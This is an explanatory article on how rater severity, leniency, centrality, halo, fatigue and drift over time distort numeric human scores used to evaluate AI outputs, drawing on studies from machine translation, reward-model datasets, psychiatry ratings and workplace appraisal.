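# Rater Bias and Calibration Drift in Numeric Human Evaluations of AI

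## What a numeric rating measures, and what else it contains

A numeric human rating is a score that a person gives a piece of work on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 5 or 0 to 100. Developers of AI systems collect many such scores and use them to measure the quality of the systems' outputs. But each score also depends on the person who gave it. Suppose two people rate the same chatbot answer out of 10. One gives it 5, their usual score for competent work, because it is correct and does its job. The other gives it 8 because nothing is wrong with it, and they reserve 9 and 10 for answers that impress them. They might agree on every strength and fault of the answer and still be three points apart because they use the numbers differently.

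Professionals differ by this much too. In *Hy-MT3* (2026), Tencent's Hunyuan team had ten professional annotators score the same 651 translations between Chinese and English from 0 to 100. The ten scores for a single translation had an average standard deviation of 15.57 points. If scores with that spread follow a bell curve, about one in six pairs of annotators will differ by 30 points or more, equivalent to the gap between a 5 and an 8 on a scale from 0 to 10.

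### Where the scores go

Raters are the people who give the scores, though many papers call them annotators, reviewers or judges. Their work on AI outputs is best documented in machine translation, where the annual WMT conference runs a contest between systems. *In the Blind* (2026) reports 383 raters, 48 systems and 102,060 annotation items in the 2026 human evaluation. The raters used Error Span Annotation (ESA), in which they mark the errors in a translation and then, guided by these marks, score its quality from 0 to 100. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) describes ESA as one of two de facto gold standards at WMT.

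People also use human scores to decide which automated judges to trust. WMT (2026) takes programs that predict translation quality and ranks them by how well their predictions correlate with human scores. Some of these programs also learned from human scores. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025) reports that MetricX-25's training data include 0-to-100 ratings given between 2015 and 2023, mostly by non-experts.

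Reward models predict how people would rate an answer, and developers use those predictions to train chatbots. To build a public dataset, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, had about 1,000 annotators rate answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Their reward models learn to reproduce those ratings, including any rater habits that remain in them. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, point out that large examination boards score essays with big pools of trained, long-serving raters, while AI developers often hire crowd workers or temporary experts. A few unusual raters can change the result when the pool is small.

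### The basic equation

A simple model of a rating has three parts:

score = quality of the output + rater offset + noise

Quality is the score an output deserves under some reference standard, and nobody observes it directly. The rater offset is how many points a rater scores above or below a reference rater or the pool's average, and it stays the same across outputs. Noise is whatever changes between scorings, such as a lapse of attention or a misread sentence.

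Suppose two raters give a chatbot answer a 5 and an 8, and the pool would give it a 6 on average. The raters could have offsets of −1 and +2 with no noise, or offsets of zero with noise of −1 and +2. We can't tell which from one score each. If both raters score thirty more answers and the second stays about three points higher, the cause is the offsets. If the gap keeps changing sign, that suggests noise.

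Asking the same person twice measures the noise more directly. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two model responses were on a five-point scale, and later rated some of the pairs again in reversed order. Over 24 repeats on each of three dimensions, the average change was between 0.21 and 0.33 points, and no rating moved by more than one point. Different annotators who rated the same pair were two or more points apart in 16 to 22 per cent of comparisons. The number of repeats is small, but the results suggest that people agree more closely with their own earlier ratings than with other people's.

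Repeated scores from one automated judge differ only by noise, while scores from different people also differ by each person's offset. *Hy-MT3* also reports that an automated judge, run ten times on each translation, had a spread of only 3.31 points, and concludes that its scores are far more consistent than human ones. But this compares two different quantities, because the spread among ten people includes their offsets. If the automated judge scored every translation ten points too high, its runs would agree just as closely.

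The equation also assumes that each output has a single true quality. A rater who wants brevity and a rater who wants detail may both have good reason to score the same answer differently, and the equation has no separate term for this. The difference in taste becomes part of the offset if it affects every output equally, and part of the noise otherwise. Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, describe models that add a term for raters who systematically prefer one system to another.

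### Names for the habits

Severity is a rater's tendency to score lower than other raters on outputs of equal quality, and leniency is the tendency to score higher. In the equation, they are negative and positive offsets, respectively. In *Rater effects*, a survey from language testing, Eckes (2017) reports that specialists generally regard severity and leniency as the most pervasive and damaging rater effect.

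Centrality is the use of the middle of the scale only, which makes good and bad outputs look more alike. An offset cannot represent it, because an offset moves all of a rater's scores by the same amount. Centrality pulls scores in from both ends, and it needs a multiplier:

score = midpoint + a × (quality − midpoint) + noise, with a between 0 and 1

With a midpoint of 6 and *a* = 0.5, outputs that deserve 3 and 9 get 4.5 and 7.5 before noise, which halves the difference between them. Both kinds of habit can appear in a very small group. In *SHOE* (2026), five annotators rated similarity from 0 to 4 under the same criteria. One gave 0 more often than the others, another gave 4 most often, and two mostly stayed around the middle.

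Rater drift is a change over time in one rater's severity or use of the scale. Many statistical models of rating leave it out; *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) lists among their usual assumptions that a rater's severity does not depend on the order in which the work is rated. Shared drift is a change over time in the standard of the whole pool. It is harder to detect because adding one point to every rater's offset and subtracting one point from every output's quality leaves the scores in the equation unchanged. A pool that has become one point more lenient therefore produces the same scores as a pool whose standard held while the outputs improved by one point.

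Whether a method can detect a shift in ratings depends on what it compares raters with. Eckes distinguishes an internal frame of reference, which compares raters with each other, from an external one, which compares them with benchmark scores, usually agreed by experts. An internal comparison reveals a rater who has moved away from the group, but not a group that has moved together.

### Why averaging cures noise and may not cure bias

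Averaging more scores reduces the effect of random disagreement. If the noise in one score has a standard deviation of 1 point, the noise in the average of 100 independent scores has a standard deviation of 0.1. Averaging does not reduce a constant offset, so if a rater who is one point too lenient scores 100 outputs, the average will still be about one point too high, even with little random noise.

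Averaging over more raters reduces the error from their offsets, provided that the offsets differ. If offsets in the pool have a standard deviation of 1 point and four randomly chosen raters share the work equally, the error from offsets in the average rating has a standard deviation of half a point, whether the four score 100 outputs or 100,000. Adding raters doesn't remove leniency that the whole pool shares. Averaging also helps little when different groups of raters score systems A and B, because the difference between the groups becomes part of the measured difference between the systems.

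Quality may account for less than a third of the variance in a single person's score. Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026), in *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, fitted the basic equation to 1,053 crowd evaluations of 200 conversations about films. Each evaluation had 18 questions on a five-point scale. Differences between the conversations accounted for 30 per cent of the variance in a single person's score for both accuracy and satisfaction, and 12 per cent for humanness. Offset and noise made up the rest. Averaging about five raters per conversation would raise the two figures to 69 and 41 per cent.

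Müller and colleagues go further and name strict and lenient baselines as the primary source of the disagreement, because a simpler model with no term for the rater put the share at zero for 17 of the 18 questions. This inference looks shaky. Their formula for the 30 per cent includes the variance between raters in its denominator, and the simpler model includes the same variance in its residual, so the two should give similar answers when conversations are assigned at random. The zeros may just reflect a poor fit of the simpler model. The low shares are informative, but they do not show how the remaining variance divides between offset and noise.

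Such shares also depend on which outputs the raters scored. *Poolwise* (2026) puts the reliability of a single HelpSteer2 rater at 0.62 for helpfulness and 0.26 for coherence. The coherence figure is probably low partly because nearly all the answers were coherent, with an average score of 3.64 out of 4. When outputs differ little in quality, even modest offsets and noise make up most of the variation in scores.

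### Scoring one output, or choosing between two

All of the ratings above are absolute, meaning that a rater scores each output on its own on a fixed scale. In comparative judgment, the rater sees two or more outputs together and picks the best. This is attractive because when one person judges two outputs by the same standard, that person's offset in the equation cancels, leaving the difference in quality plus the noise from both judgments.

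A choice between two answers also doesn't record how good they are overall. Someone who picks the better of two bad answers doesn't show that both are bad. Wang and colleagues make the related point that scores from reward models trained on such choices can be compared only between answers to the same prompt.

In practice, evaluations mix absolute scoring with comparison. Wang and colleagues had each annotator rate two answers to the same prompt one after the other, so that a large difference in quality would produce a large difference in score. WMT planned a contrastive human evaluation for 2026 and still collects ESA scores from it. O'Neill, Delany and Mac Namee start with absolute ratings but treat each set as an ordering, hoping that discarding the absolute values will also remove the raters' biases.

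### Ordinal and interval scales

The basic equation adds and subtracts points, which assumes that every point is worth the same. This is true on an interval scale, such as temperature in degrees Celsius. An ordinal scale gives only the order, so an 8 is better than a 7 by an unknown amount.

Rating scales for AI outputs are usually ordinal, meaning that their points are ranked but the steps between them are not necessarily equal. One example is the seven-point scale for factual accuracy that OpenAI's raters used on news summaries, which Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish reprint. A 7 means no incorrect statements or misleading implications. A summary that adds anything to the article, however small, can get at most a 5. A 4 means at least one substantial error or addition, and a 1 means the summary is completely wrong. The rubric does not describe 2, 3 or 6. The two points between 5 and 7 may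 therefore separate one trivial error from none, while the three points between 1 and 4 separate a completely wrong summary from one with a single serious error.

The spacing between rating labels matters when ratings are averaged. Syiem and Velloso (2026), in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, note that the labels 1 to 5 could be replaced with 1, 2, 7, 16 and 41 without losing information, because the order is the same. If system A is rated 3 and 3 and system B is rated 1 and 4, A has the higher average with the usual labels (3 to 2.5), but B has the higher average with the new ones (8.5 to 7). The raters' judgments are the same in both cases, and only the assumed size of the steps between ratings differs.

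Raters may treat equal intervals as unequal even on a finer scale. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) recounts that the earliest contests in text generation used continuous scales because annotators might not see the steps of a Likert scale (a short row of ordered options) as equal. But raters using a slider from 0 to 100 may still treat the stretch from 30 to 40 differently from the stretch from 85 to 95. Sometimes raters do not even use the points of a scale as ordered steps. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) report that the makers of a hate-speech dataset had to merge one question's five options into two for this reason. Sachdeva and Boudol found similar disorder among nine language models acting as raters, on questions where the models agreed closely with each other, so agreement alone does not show that a scale works.

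Researchers have long disputed how much harm the equal-steps assumption does. Syiem and Velloso report wide agreement that ratings from a single question should not be analyzed with methods that assume equal steps, but continuing disagreement about sums and averages over several questions. Howcroft and Rieser simulated ratings with a known difference between two systems and counted how often each type of analysis detected it. An analysis that treated the ratings as ordinal did about as well with 50 items as an equal-steps analysis did with 100.

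The equation is still a useful approximation, mainly in the middle of a scale. It fails near the ends because a rater who is two points too lenient cannot give an 11 to an output that deserves a 9.

### Two meanings of calibration

Raters are calibrated when they agree on what a score stands for, so that a 7 from one rater means the same as a 7 from another, or from the same rater last month. Wang and colleagues use the word in this sense when they write of a "more calibrated score". In machine learning, the word more often describes stated probabilities. A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 70 per cent chance happen 70 per cent of the time. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) uses this second sense to describe a correction to overconfident models of human preference. Calibration drift in human ratings is a loss of calibration in the first sense, agreement about what scores mean.

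### A short history

The problem is much older than AI. Francis Edgeworth wrote about the "element of chance" in competitive examinations in 1890. In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike found that superiors' ratings of the same person on separate traits, such as intelligence and physique, correlated too highly to be believable. He named this effect halo, and *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early textbook, attributes it to the judge's general attitude to the person. Monroe (1923), in *The Constant and Variable Errors of Educational Measurements*, separated the errors now called bias and noise. *The personal equation in ratings* (1933) concluded that others had greatly overestimated the effect of spurious differences between judges' averages and spreads, and that better technique could keep it very small. In 1989 Mike Linacre published the many-facet Rasch model, which estimates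 the quality of the work and the severity of the raters together. Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)* stresses that the model treats each rater as an independent expert with their own severity rather than as a "scoring machine". Wolfe, Moulder and Myford (2001), in *Detecting differential rater functioning over time (DRIFT)*, used a model of this family to look for raters whose scoring changed over time. AI researchers have recently adopted this kind of model. In 2026 Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied it to OpenAI's summary ratings, and Sachdeva and Boudol applied it to language models that rate hate speech. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fitted it separately to human and machine raters of summaries.

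## Inflated, severe and middle-of-the-scale scoring

One equation can combine an offset with the multiplier that represents centrality, here called the slope:

score = offset + slope × quality + noise

The slope is how many points a rater's score rises when the quality of the output rises by one point. A rater with an offset of 0 and a slope of 1 matches the reference standard. The table shows the scores that five raters would give, without noise, to a bad output that deserves 3 and a good one that deserves 8 on a scale from 0 to 10.

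| Rater | Offset | Slope | Bad output (3) | Good output (8) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 1 | 3 | 8 | 5 |
| Severe | −2 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Lenient | +2 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Central | +2.5 | 0.5 | 4 | 6.5 | 2.5 |
| Severe and central | +0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 4.5 | 2.5 |

People might call both the severe rater and the central one conservative, but only the central rater makes the two outputs look more alike.

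The offset alone measures severity only when the slope is 1. The central rater has an offset of +2.5 but still scores the good output 1.5 points too low. When the slope is below 1, a rater matches the reference at a quality of offset ÷ (1 − slope), which is 5 here, and is lenient below that point and severe above it. So if raters' slopes differ, comparing their severity is meaningful only at a stated quality, such as that of the average output. The matching point can also lie away from the middle of the scale. Eckes uses the term restriction of range for scores that bunch around any point of the scale, and treats centrality as a special case. The opposite of centrality is extremity, a preference for the ends of the scale, which corresponds to a slope above 1.

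A low slope also gives noise more influence. If the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 1 point, the reference rater will score the bad output above the good one in about one of every 5,000 comparisons, and the central rater in about one of every 26. Stretching the central rater's scores afterwards doesn't reduce these errors, because it stretches the noise by the same factor.

### Ceiling effects

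A lenient rater can't separate good work from excellent work when both get the top score. With an offset of +2 on a scale that ends at 10, outputs that deserve 8, 9 and 10 all get 10. The rater also seems to have a low slope, because outputs that deserve 6 and 10 get 8 and 10, which shrinks a 4-point difference to 2. Inflated scoring therefore loses the most information when the outputs are good. Severe raters have the same problem at the bottom of the scale.

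Scores can also cluster at the top because the work actually meets the standard. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) studied an AI job interviewer that human reviewers scored on nine families of checks. The median family got full marks in more than 90 per cent of recordings, so almost all movement in the overall index came from a few families. The agent may have earned those marks, but scores already at the maximum can't show further improvement, whether or not the raters are lenient.

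### Halo, and severity that depends on the criterion

Raters often score one output on several criteria, and a halo effect occurs when their impression of one criterion influences their scores on others. For example, an answer may get high marks for accuracy because it is well written. But good work is often good in several ways, so a high correlation between scores doesn't prove halo on its own. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of automated essay scoring, counts as halo only the correlation among a rater's sub-scores that true ability doesn't explain.

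Comparing several raters on the same outputs gives better evidence. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists score 360 AI responses to invented mental-health messages on eight criteria, each from 1 to 5. The criteria included empathy and "boundaries", which measured how clearly the response set out the AI's limitations. The correlation between these two scores was 0.90 for psychiatrist B, 0.40 for A and 0.05 for C. All three read the same responses, so the differences must come from the psychiatrists. B's high correlation looks like a halo effect. C's low correlation doesn't prove finer judgment, though, because C gave 92 per cent of the responses a 2 for boundaries, which leaves little variation to correlate with the empathy scores.

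Halo makes an average over criteria less reliable than it seems. Suppose a rater scores five criteria, and each score has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 point. Suppose also that a mistaken overall impression shifts all five scores by the same amount, and that this shift has a standard deviation of 1 point. The error in the average then has a standard deviation of about 1.1 points, compared with about 0.6 if all the errors were independent.

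A rater may also be severe on one criterion and not on another. Psychiatrist C averaged 0.55 points below A across all criteria, but 1.69 points below on boundaries and 1.24 below on empathy. On the two criteria about potential harm, C gave the highest scores of the three raters. Adding 0.55 to all of C's scores would therefore undercorrect the boundaries and empathy scores and push the harm scores further above the other raters' scores. Jafari and colleagues define 5 as the best score on every criterion but then interpret C's high harm scores as signs of greater harm, so it is unclear whether C was lenient on those criteria or unusually worried about harm.

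### Four raters and 148 teams

The four raters in *Too Late to Prune* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) differed greatly in severity. The experiment tested when access to an AI assistant helps creative teams. Each of 148 three-person teams combined two everyday objects, such as a backpack and a pet accessory, into one or more new products. The raters, two industry experts and two doctoral researchers, each scored all of the nearly 400 proposals without knowing which teams had used AI. The composite of their scores for originality, appropriateness and elaboration could range from about 1 to 7.7.

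The four raters' average composite scores were 3.05, 4.19, 5.10 and 5.36. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, was only 0.03 for the team scores. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means that two scores for the same team are no closer than two picked at random. But the correlations between pairs of raters ranged from 0.35 to 0.55, which indicates that the raters ranked the teams somewhat similarly.

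Both results can be right because they count different things. For scores on a numeric scale,

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement

Observed disagreement is the average squared difference between two scores for the same output. Expected disagreement is the average squared difference between any two scores in the data, whichever outputs they belong to. Suppose one rater gives three outputs 2, 3 and 4, and another gives them 4, 5 and 6. The scores for each output differ by 2, so the observed disagreement is 4. The average squared difference over all 15 pairs of the six scores is also 4, so alpha is 0. The correlation is 1, because it adjusts for each rater's average and spread before comparing their scores, while alpha counts differences in either as disagreement.

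An alpha near zero therefore doesn't show that the four raters scored at random, but correcting for severity would not make them interchangeable. Huang and colleagues fitted a model that controls for AI access and task. Of the remaining variance, about 54 per cent comes from differences between the raters' averages, 15 per cent comes from differences between teams and proposals, and 31 per cent is residual. With the differences between the raters' averages removed, teams and proposals would still account for only about a third of what is left.

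Part of the residual may reflect differences in raters' tastes. Teams with early AI access beat teams without AI by 0.88 standard deviations in the harshest rater's scores, but by 0.12 in the next harshest rater's. Offsets and slopes cannot explain this gap, because each advantage is measured relative to the spread of that rater's own scores.

In other studies, raters do not agree even partly on the ranking. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three annotators rated eight AI systems on a test of emotional writing, and the rank correlations between pairs of annotators were −0.36, 0.00 and 0.07. Removing the annotators' offsets would not change their rankings.

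### How much of a rating belongs to the rater

Performance appraisal offers much larger samples. *Understanding the latent structure of job performance ratings* (Scullen, Mount and Goff, 2000) analyzed ratings of 2,350 managers in one dataset and 2,142 in another. Each manager, two bosses, two peers and two subordinates scored three aspects of that manager's performance. The raters' own tendencies accounted for 62 and 53 per cent of the variance in the two datasets, the managers' performance for 21 and 25 per cent, and random error for 11 and 18 per cent.

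These tendencies include severity, halo, the rater's personal opinion of the manager, and anything else that makes one rater's scores correlate with each other but not with other raters' scores.

Critics have disputed both the size of the rater effect and its meaning. *Rater Source Effects Are Alive and Well After All* argues that a rater's role, such as boss or peer, matters much more than Scullen and colleagues had found. In *The Implications of Unconfounding Multisource Performance Ratings*, Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues report that individual raters explained 57.6 per cent of the variance in that paper and roles explained 22 per cent. They also warn that the type of statistical model Scullen and colleagues used can mislead. When they estimated the effects of roles and individual raters together in two samples of their own, individual raters explained only 17 and 6 per cent of the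 variance in scores for separate skills, and less after averaging over raters.

A second analysis of the same data, for supervisors alone, gave a very different answer. *Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability*, by Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues, attributes 50 to 70 per cent of the variance in the first sample to raters, depending on how much averaging went into the scores. The rater's share evidently depends a great deal on which raters and which effects the model includes. Supervisors' general severity or leniency made up 17 to 22 per cent of the variance, and their views of particular people made up 26 to 34 per cent, so Scullen's 62 per cent should not be read as a measure of severity alone.

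Jackson and colleagues also report an objection by the psychologists Kevin Murphy and Richard DeShon, who see no clear reason to treat all rater variance as error. One supervisor may know an employee from client meetings and another from logistics, and the employee may really be better at one than the other. *Rater source factors represent important subcomponents of the criterion construct space* similarly argues that differences between bosses, peers and subordinates may be "alternative, perhaps equally valid perspectives". Some evidence supports this. The usual estimate of agreement between supervisors is 0.52, but Jackson and colleagues cite provisional estimates of about 0.80 for studies in which two raters watched the same person at the same time. Those studies covered only a few occupations, so the difference may have other causes too.

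This defence is weaker for people who rate AI outputs. The four raters of product ideas read the same proposals, and the three psychiatrists read the same responses, so their disagreements must come from how they judged the text and used the scale.

### Why raters keep different habits

Vague scale labels may be one reason raters differ in severity. The rubric in Huang and colleagues' study defined originality but not what a 3 or a 5 for originality looked like, so each rater had to decide. Zhang and Esposito's reviewers differed in severity on items that asked for a judgment of degree, but hardly at all on items that recorded an event. Better labels would probably not eliminate these differences. Jafari and colleagues gave the psychiatrists detailed descriptions for every criterion and a 90-minute practice session, and two of them still differed by 1.69 points on boundaries.

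Raters may read the same label but judge the output against different standards. Eckes describes scoring as an active process that draws on a rater's professional experience and expectations about performance. Psychiatrist A judged boundaries by what an AI could reasonably do in a single reply, while Psychiatrist C looked for an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. A rater's job title poorly predicts such standards. In Huang and colleagues' study, the harshest and most generous raters were both industry experts.

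Politeness and incentives have a clearer role in workplace ratings. Jackson and colleagues describe theories in which office politics and a rater's own goals influence the score. For example, a manager might inflate a rating to avoid an awkward conversation. Raters of AI outputs usually have no such relationship with the system. The psychiatrists and the raters of product ideas didn't know which model or experimental condition they were scoring, yet they still differed widely, so large differences can arise without these motives. The motives could still matter when raters know whose product they are scoring, or when they are paid per item and can earn more by quickly giving a default score.

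Raters who want to avoid being outliers would mainly score near the middle of the scale. On a scale from 1 to 7, a score of 4 can never be more than 3 points from a colleague's score, while a 7 can be 6 points away, so raters who expect trouble for disagreeing have a reason to choose 4. This explanation is plausible, but a narrow spread of scores doesn't confirm it, because a rater may see few differences between the outputs. A better test would be to tell only some raters that their agreement with colleagues counts, then compare the slopes of the two groups.

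Cultural response styles are habits, more common in some populations than in others, of choosing the middle or the ends of a scale. They are hard to isolate in multilingual evaluations of AI because each language tends to have its own raters and outputs. If scores are lower in one language, the raters may be severe or the outputs may be worse. Culture is unlikely to explain most of the differences within a single-language study. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, all the product proposals were in Chinese, yet the raters' averages spanned 2.3 points.

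### When a severe rater has a point

A severe rater may simply have a stricter view of what makes an output good, although all of these explanations treat severity as something to remove. Jafari and colleagues argue that this is true of the psychiatrists. C gave a 2 for boundaries to 96 per cent of the responses that A had given a 4. C explained afterwards that a high score required the explicit reminder, and was surprised that so few responses included it. Psychiatrist A thought it was enough for a response to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy. Jafari and colleagues consider both positions defensible and object to averaging the scores, because a 3 would represent neither psychiatrist's judgment.

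The interviews make this reading credible but don't settle it, because they took place after the scoring, and people can find good reasons for a habit once someone asks about it. If C's explanation is right, responses that contain the reminder should score well above 2, and the others should not. Jafari and colleagues released the responses and the scores, so other researchers can check this. A stronger test would be an experiment in which the rater scores two versions of the same response, one with the reminder and one without. A rater who holds C's stated view will score them far apart, while one who merely dislikes high numbers will mark both down equally.

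The pattern across criteria is weaker evidence. If a rater scores two points low on everything from grammar to safety, habit is the simpler explanation, although some people have high standards for everything. A gap that is large on boundaries and small elsewhere suggests a specific disagreement, or at least a different reading of that part of the rubric. If features of the outputs predict the differences that remain after removing each rater's offset and slope, the raters probably value different things.

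When a rater scores every output two points lower than colleagues do, the scores alone cannot show why. The rater may sincerely believe that all current chatbot answers are two points worse than the colleagues think, or may agree with them but score lower out of habit. To find out which, an evaluator has to ask for something other than a score, such as whether the answer is good enough to send to a customer. If one rater gives an answer 5 and another gives it 8, but both would send it, they probably just use the numbers differently. If the first would hold it back, they disagree about the answer itself, and adding three points to the first rater's score would erase a real objection.

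## How one rater's standard changes over time

A rater's offset and slope can both change as the work goes on. If *t* is the time at which the rater gives a score, the equation becomes

score = offset(*t*) + slope(*t*) × quality + noise(*t*)

A rater whose offset rises is becoming more lenient, and one whose slope falls is giving good and bad outputs more similar scores. If the noise grows, the rater has become less consistent, even when the average score stays the same.

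Suppose a rater scores the same unchanged output once a week on a scale from 0 to 100. The scores might change in any of these ways:

| Pattern | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Week 5 | Week 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual drift | 60 | 62 | 64 | 66 | 68 | 70 |
| Jump | 60 | 60 | 60 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Growing inconsistency | 60 | 61 | 58 | 64 | 52 | 65 |

An evaluator who compares the average of the first three weeks with that of the last three can detect both the drift and the jump but can't tell them apart, and will miss the growing inconsistency almost completely. The evaluator could correct the drift by subtracting a little more each week, and the jump by subtracting 10 points from week 4 onwards. Subtraction can't correct the inconsistency, because the errors have no constant direction.

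A rater's standard is most likely to jump between sessions. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026), two experienced researchers labelled 1,000 uses of the phrase "rather than" in scientific papers as annoying or legitimate, in two batches on different days. One annotator's rate of "annoying" labels jumped between the batches but was flat within each. Part of that jump may come from the sentences, since the second batch favoured papers from 2026, which annoyed the annotators much more often than papers from 2019. Hidden repeats avoid this problem because the sentence stays the same. On 80 hidden repeats, the two annotators gave the same label as before in 61 and 67 cases.

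One part of a rater's standard can also stay the same while another changes. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, had an expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and give each segment one of seven labels for its role in the story. When the expert repeated the task months later, the segment boundaries were in much the same places, but the labels differed in every myth. The expert went through much the same roles in both readings but started them one step apart.

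A rater's severity may also change without a trend. *Leniency of Raters across Time-Points*, a note on a statistical model by Hung and Wang that lets severity change between occasions, describes raters whose severity followed no predictable pattern. Even so, the same rater was always the most severe.

### Practice that makes judging feel easier

Rating gets easier with practice, and raters may mistake that ease for quality in what they rate. Psychologists call the ease of processing something fluency, and Winkielman, Jasko and Yoo (2025) discuss it as one internal cause of how people value things. O'Connor and Cheema (2018), in *Do Evaluations Rise With Experience?*, tested whether this mistake makes ratings rise over a long series.

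O'Connor and Cheema began with *Dancing with the Stars*, a television contest in which the same three judges had served for 20 seasons. The judges' 5,511 scores rose on average from season to season. Better dancing could explain the rise, but it remained after O'Connor and Cheema controlled for the professional dance partners' experience. The University of Virginia's *From Amazon to ‘Dancing with the Stars,’ Judges’ Ratings Rise Over Time* adds that guest judges' scores showed no upward trend. That comparison is useful because guests judged the same contest without the years of practice.

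University grades followed the same pattern. The Association for Psychological Science's *Ratings Rise Over Time Because They Feel Easier to Make* describes data from 991 course sections from 2000 to 2009, although the University of Virginia gives the number as 1,854 courses. When the same instructor taught a course repeatedly, its average grade rose from a B+ to an A- over about 20 offerings. On the usual American scale, that is a rise from 3.3 to 3.7, or about 0.02 points per offering, which an instructor would hardly notice. Neither general grade inflation nor improvement in the instructors or students explained the rise.

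The clearest evidence comes from an experiment where 168 students rated ten short stories over two weeks, one a day, in random order. Because the order was random, the later stories were no better on average, yet ratings tended to rise with each story. The students said that rating had become easier, quicker and more enjoyable, but they didn't believe their ratings had become more favourable. Asking raters whether their standards have changed is therefore a poor test of drift.

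Because the order was random, there is strong evidence that ratings rise with experience, but the reason is less certain. In another study, O'Connor and Cheema found that a growing sense of ease statistically accounted for the rise. But people may instead find a story easier to rate because they like it more. Raters may also hold back the top scores until they have seen how good the items get. An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by making the rating form harder to use halfway through. If ease causes the rise, ratings should then drop.

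Raters' tendency to give higher ratings over time may not carry over fully to AI evaluation. O'Connor suggests giving raters an explicit standard, which many AI rubrics are meant to provide. Voters on Chatbot Arena, a site where the public compares chatbots, became harsher over time instead.

### Pull from the previous output

A score can depend on what the rater saw just before. A simple model adds a term to the rater's usual score:

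score = usual score + *k* × (previous score − average score)

If *k* is positive, the next score moves towards the previous one, which psychologists call assimilation. If *k* is negative, it moves away from the previous one, which they call contrast. For example, if a rater's average is 6 and an output would usually get a 6, then with *k* = 0.2 the output gets 6.6 after a 9 and 5.4 after a 3. With *k* = −0.2, it gets 5.4 after a 9 and 6.6 after a 3.

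Assimilation can be deliberate. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine software practitioners grade a language model's outputs. One practitioner twice gave a bad grade to an output that did not seem bad, to be consistent with earlier grades.

The mix of recent outputs can also shift a rater's standard. Zamaraeva and colleagues kept some 2019 sentences in their second batch because how common a category is in a sample can change how readily annotators apply its label. If annoying sentences become rare, an annotator may start to mark milder ones. Chatbot evaluations could have the same problem when a new model makes fewer serious errors and raters begin to penalize small ones more heavily.

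Unlike drift, the pull from the previous output has no lasting direction. In a random order, good and bad outputs are equally likely to come before any given output, so the pull averages out over many outputs. Random order doesn't stop drift, and outputs rated late still get the later standard. But it spreads the drift evenly across the systems being compared, so no system gains from having most of its outputs scored on lenient days.

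### Fatigue

Tired raters may miss faults, fall back on a default score or become less consistent. *BanglaMemeX* (2026), a collection of 3,000 labelled memes, set a soft limit of 40 to 50 memes per annotator per day. Annotators in a trial phase had reported that beyond this number they were less attentive and found fine distinctions harder, particularly for sarcasm and offensiveness. These reports are plausible, but the experience of the students in O'Connor and Cheema's experiment is a reason to check them against the labels.

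Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, identified nine image annotators whose accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of a session. All nine had passed the dataset's attention checks, so such checks can miss a real decline. Mou and colleagues selected these annotators because their accuracy fell, so the example doesn't show how common such declines are.

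They also cite a workshop in which 197 radiologists read mammograms. The radiologists correctly cleared 82.74 per cent of healthy cases early in the morning and 71.70 per cent late in the morning. The drop could be due to fatigue, but it could also be a change in severity, because radiologists who become quicker to call an image suspicious will raise more false alarms. To tell the two apart, one would also need to know whether the radiologists caught more of the cancers late in the morning.

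Longer runs of identical labels are another possible sign of fatigue. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) had three students label the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. The average run grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 tweets during training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last batches. They interpret this as a sign that two of the annotators were labeling with little thought. But the evidence is weak, because randomly ordered labels in the dataset's final proportions would form runs averaging about 1.6 tweets. An annotator who simply began to use one label more often would also produce longer runs.

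Labeling speed was no better a warning sign in that project. The typical time between labels fell from about 20 seconds to under 9, but most of that drop came before agreement began to fall sharply, so faster work may reflect practice as much as carelessness.

### Losing hold of the training examples

Raters usually learn a scale from example outputs that experts have scored. As their memory of the examples fades, they may compare new outputs with recent ones or with a standard of their own. Quellmalz (1980), in *Problems in Stabilizing the Judgment Process*, describes raters gradually departing from shared criteria within a scoring session, and distinguishes this from differences in how raters apply the criteria in different sessions. If raters' standards shift in different directions as they forget the examples, agreement should fall as time passes after training.

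The tweet project fits this prediction. The three annotators trained on 65 tweets and discussed their disagreements before the main work began. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, they scored 0.92 in the first batch and 0.60 in the seventh, about two months later. The drop shows that their judgments diverged, but it doesn't identify which annotators changed.

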